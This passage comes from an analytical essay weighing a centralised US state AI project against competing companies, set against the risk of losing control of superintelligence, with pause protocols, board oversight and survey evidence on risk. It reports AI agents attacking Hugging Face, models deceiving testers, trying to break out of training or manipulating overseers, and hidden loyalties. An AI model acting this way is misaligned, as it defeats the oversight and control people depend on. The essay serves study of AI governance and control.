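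But a government can interrupt research it does not own. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut off two models for all its customers with just a letter, though an order to stop training might need a different legal basis. Companies can also stop on their own, as OpenAI did when it delayed major training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Leaders who can stop a project may still be unwilling to. Gladstone AI expected a national project to cost well over $300 billion a year. A government that had spent this much to beat China would find it hard to pause just as the system became dangerous. A company would face similar pressure from its investors, but the government would also have told voters that the country's survival depended on winning.

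### Who would notice a problem

Companies do not tell the government everything. Dozens of people in government and at AI companies complained to Gladstone AI that some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear, and that researchers are not allowed to share their concerns with the government. A former OpenAI researcher said the function of the company's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. In a central project, officials could question the researchers directly.

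People outside a state project would probably see much less of its work than they see of a company's. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose a company's mistakes, and a central project would remove those competitors. Independent evaluators such as METR might be unable to publish what they found. The Manhattan Project showed that secrecy can keep scientists' warnings from the president.

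The government would also have trouble running the research. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists who spoke to Gladstone AI, including some who worked for the government, doubted that it could manage such a project day to day. AI research needs fast decisions about people and money. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent either. He points out that early in the atomic programme Enrico Fermi waited months for just $6,000, and that Leo Szilard thought slow officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year. Strict vetting would shrink the pool of researchers too, since many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

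Gladstone AI suggests that companies build the system while a government department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises them and keeps a close watch on security, control and the chain of command. This resembles Aschenbrenner's consortium more than a central project. It would keep the companies' expertise, but the department would need enough experts of its own to judge whether the companies' safety claims were true.

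### Profit and military advantage

Companies and governments would have different reasons to neglect control of AI. Gladstone AI found that companies mostly used control techniques to protect their brands, such as by stopping a model from saying something controversial. They had little commercial reason to pay for research that would matter only once a superintelligence existed. Many company insiders also doubted that their leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving people. A government could pay for the neglected research in its own project, but it could also do so through grants to companies and universities.

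A military project might deliberately loosen its control over its AI. The security specialists who spoke to Gladstone AI thought a national project could protect itself only if it carried out offensive operations against its adversaries from the start. Jeremie and Edouard Harris say the project might choose to contain its AI less strictly so that it could help with hacking. A company that sells office software has much less reason to connect a poorly understood system to hostile networks, although AI companies do test their models' hacking skills.

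This is some of the most specific support for the military part of the conditions premise, and it comes from people who think the United States may need such a project. They also propose safeguards, including a full-time official for AI control who would report directly to the project's leaders. But that official would have to argue against an operation that other officials considered urgent.

### One set of leaders

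If several companies are building superintelligence, the least careful one may determine what happens to everyone. A central project would avoid this, but its safety would depend on the judgement of one small group. When one company's leaders dismiss a warning, a rival may take it seriously and show that the problem is real, but a central project would have no domestic rival to do this.

Aschenbrenner, who fears a coup by the head of a private AI company, argues that these companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". Courts, elections and the expectation that generals will refuse illegal orders have lasted much longer. He would also require the Senate to confirm a state project's main officials.

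But those older checks work partly because a would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate. AI could remove that need by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Gladstone AI warns that a political appointee with a four-year term might hold more power than any leader in history. Forethought adds that a central project would make it easier to hide an AI system's loyalty to particular people, because there would be fewer independent experts to find it. Rules limiting the project would also be easier to reverse than competition between companies.

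If a project head used the system to escape the control of the president and Congress, that would be an institutional loss of control, even if the system always obeyed someone. A hidden loyalty would also make the system harder to test, because testers might not be able to tell it from misalignment.

### Two overall judgements

Forethought guesses that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but considers the question very unclear. It does not expect centralising to do much to reduce the risk of AI takeover, which is close to technical loss of control, because a fiercer race with China would offset the benefit of ending the race at home.

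The note puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and accepts that its verdict could be wrong if the danger is greater. But a higher estimate would favour a central project only if it were less likely to lose control of its AI. The note also says that the difference between a good and a bad central project is larger than the difference between one project and several. This is probably right, so comparing one project with several in general terms can't tell us much about which is safer.

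MIRI, which wants an international halt, rates the risks of both arrangements in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The equal ratings for loss of control are weak evidence that a state project and companies are equally dangerous. MIRI thinks loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so almost any route to it would get the highest rating on a three-point scale.

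MIRI also lists seven ways a US national project could fail. The last column of the table below is about whether competing companies would face the same problem.

| Failure | Example | Would companies face it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a lead | China overtakes the United States | Yes, though they could still make a profit |
| Spread of dangerous abilities | Terrorists use AI to make biological weapons | Yes, and probably more often |
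| War | Rivals attack to prevent an intelligence explosion | Yes, but they might look less threatening |
| Technical limits | Progress needs more computing power than the country has | Yes |
| Misalignment | Developers rush, even though alignment is fairly easy | Yes |
| No decisive advantage | Superintelligence can't overcome nuclear deterrence | No, since they don't need one |
| Failure of governance | A small group seizes power | Yes, with company heads as the likeliest culprits |

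If a project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 48 per cent chance of avoiding them all. MIRI gives no such probabilities, but its list shows that a project can keep control of its system and still fail.

Of the risks on this list, only misalignment leads directly to a technical loss of control, and companies face it too. State sponsorship would make misalignment more likely mainly by making developers rush more, which would happen only if the race between governments is more intense than the commercial race it replaces.

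### Seven safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She asks how to make a central project less dangerous if the government decides to have one. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not give the number of experts, their names or the questions, so readers can't tell how widely experts support each idea.

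Several of the seven safety features she proposes would lose some of their value in a classified project, though she doesn't sort them by how much openness they need.

| Feature | What it would do | Does it depend on openness? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require regular reports on what models can do and protect staff who dissent | Partly, because whistleblowers may need someone outside to turn to |
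| Pause protocols | Set limits on risk and let any technical worker trigger a halt | No, but outsiders couldn't check that managers respected the limits |
| Board oversight | Give civilian experts a binding vote on training and using models | Partly, because independent experts would need security clearance |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Partly, because published reports would leave out secret material |
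| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises | No, much of this work is secret anyway |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey a treaty | Yes, because rivals must trust the methods |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they speed up the work | No, but outsiders couldn't check the limits |

Secrecy would weaken outside audits in particular. An inspector general, the official who investigates a US government department, can demand documents and receive complaints from whistleblowers. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the secret parts. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary inspectors would understand AI well enough, and suggests a special inspector general for the project. Even then, the public version of the reports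 might leave out the evidence that would alarm people.

Whistleblowers could also lack legal protection. Existing protections for government contractors cover reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers might not be able to prove such a specific danger. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

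The verification project is easier to open to foreign experts, because methods for detecting secret training runs are less sensitive than the models. Hastings-Woodhouse would put it in a national laboratory outside the main project, where those experts could help. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together similarly in 1988 to test methods for checking the size of nuclear explosions.

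### From an alarming result to a pause

Suppose an engineer notices that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the alarm would go through four stages:

1. The engineer contacts a designated colleague, who stops the training run immediately. Senior staff take turns in this job, and whoever has it stays away from the model so that it can't manipulate them.
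2. Within an hour, whoever raised the alarm sends a written justification to the internal auditors and the risk monitoring team.
3. If the threat seems credible, the report goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within a few more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. To restart, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe to continue. More than a simple majority of the board must accept it.

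The most urgent warnings could go to the president at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

This route would prevent a manager with a deadline from holding up the report, as happened to Szilard's petition. It might also have helped OpenAI, whose leaders missed an internal team's early warning in May 2026. However, stopping a training run does not stop copies of a model already running elsewhere, so the project would also need a way to shut those down.

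Letting any engineer stop the work would also help a saboteur. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff request a pause and the safety teams quickly review the request. But she thinks immediate halts are the most cautious policy, because nobody can rule out a system becoming far more capable within hours. Requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

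The fourth stage is the hardest. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that developers can't yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that set up the project to beat China might change the rules instead. She wants Congress to give the board legal authority, and suggests modeling it on a nuclear safety board where one party can hold no more than three of the five seats. These measures would make the board harder to overrule, but a determined president and Congress could still overrule it.

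Companies could adopt most of these features too, including the route from engineer to board. A government can add what companies can't provide themselves, such as a board with powers set by law, inspectors who can demand documents, and access to intelligence about rivals. But it could also use many of these powers to supervise private companies, so the safeguards alone are not enough reason to prefer a central project.

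### Investor-owned companies under government rules

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government rules, with shares that investors around the world can buy. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The host government could block unsafe products or stop the development of more advanced models, but would promise not to seize the company.

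Foreign investment in AI companies would reduce the risk of losing control mainly by giving rivals less reason to race. If Chinese investors owned part of an American AI company, they would share in its success and have some say in how it behaved. Bostrom admits that this would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today. He hopes it might make those projects smaller or less urgent, and might be enough to persuade rivals to give them up if it became clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

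Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. If all Americans owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's population. This is a surprising point about who would benefit, but it has very little bearing on whether the system would obey its operators.

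Safety would depend mostly on the government's rules, which Bostrom does not discuss in detail. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Officials might then have to work inside the company or join a board that constantly monitors it. Closer government involvement would make the arrangement more like a directed consortium.

Two of his protections for investors could also make AI harder to control. A government that had promised not to take over the company might hesitate in an emergency. He would also like to spread data centres across several countries, as far as security permits, so that no government could seize them all, but this would also prevent any single government from switching them all off.

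Forethought suggests another compromise. A central project could do only the first, very expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would leave one organisation in charge of the most dangerous step while giving it less power over everything else. The project could still keep its best models and ignore the limits.

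An international project would include other governments from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the pros and cons. Bostrom thinks such a project could take too long to set up and would be hard to keep secure, especially if its staff came from nearly 200 countries.

### An open programme on the lines of Apollo

Apollo shows that a state can run a huge project openly during a rivalry. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about half a per cent of American national income in their most expensive years, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. But NASA was a civilian agency with a legal duty to share information about its work as widely as practicable, and it launched its astronauts on live television.

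On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA published a detailed investigation that April, and Congress held public hearings. Engineers replaced the inward-opening hatch and removed much of the flammable material from the cabin. No American flew in space again until October 1968, and Apollo still reached the Moon before the end of the decade. This is good evidence that an open state programme can stop for safety even when it has a deadline and a rival.

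Openness had not prevented the fire, though, and NASA had not been fully open. During the hearings, senators learned of a critical review of the spacecraft's main contractor that NASA had not shown them. Rivalry still influenced NASA's decisions. In December 1968 it sent astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would get there first.

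An AI programme could not be as open as this, because anyone who obtained the weights could use the system. It could still publish its aims, its accidents and many of its test results. Other governments might then find it less threatening, and outside experts could check some of its safety claims. But an alignment failure might go unnoticed until it threatened everyone, whereas a rocket failure is hard to hide and mostly endangers the crew. An open AI programme would therefore need to publish problems the public would not otherwise notice, and a programme meant to give the United States a decisive military advantage would have good reason to keep those problems secret.

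### What surveys and interviews say

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. One question was how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent.

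Other respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances of any kind would have the same result, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so this broader question should have produced the higher number. The wording clearly affected the answers, and neither figure should be treated as a measurement of the risk. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

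Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The figure may be high partly because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose this work.

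Hastings-Woodhouse cites a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which found that most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and that those who knew the ideas were more worried. Learning about the ideas may have persuaded them to worry, or experts who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about them.

Forecasters disagree even more. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. The same organisers later brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them about existential catastrophe, a slightly broader category than extinction. The worried group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, even after discussing their reasons at length.

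Interviews can explore people's reasons in more depth, but the interviewer chooses whom to ask. Gladstone AI reports that alignment researchers usually put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, once built, at between 10 and 80 per cent, based on private conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Those with a financial interest in the companies gave similar answers to those without one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI. However, more disagreed with standard views like this than the interviewer had expected.

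None of these survey questions covered whether a government or a company would build the system. A 2023 survey on safety practices at AI companies received replies from 51 of the 92 experts contacted. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. The specialists who told Gladstone AI that the government would run a project badly did not estimate the chance of losing control.

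A survey could fill this gap by asking the same people for two probabilities of losing control, one for a central project and one for competing companies under the same safety rules. Someone who answered 20 per cent and 10 per cent would agree with someone who answered 0.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent that the project doubled the risk, even though their estimates differed a hundredfold.
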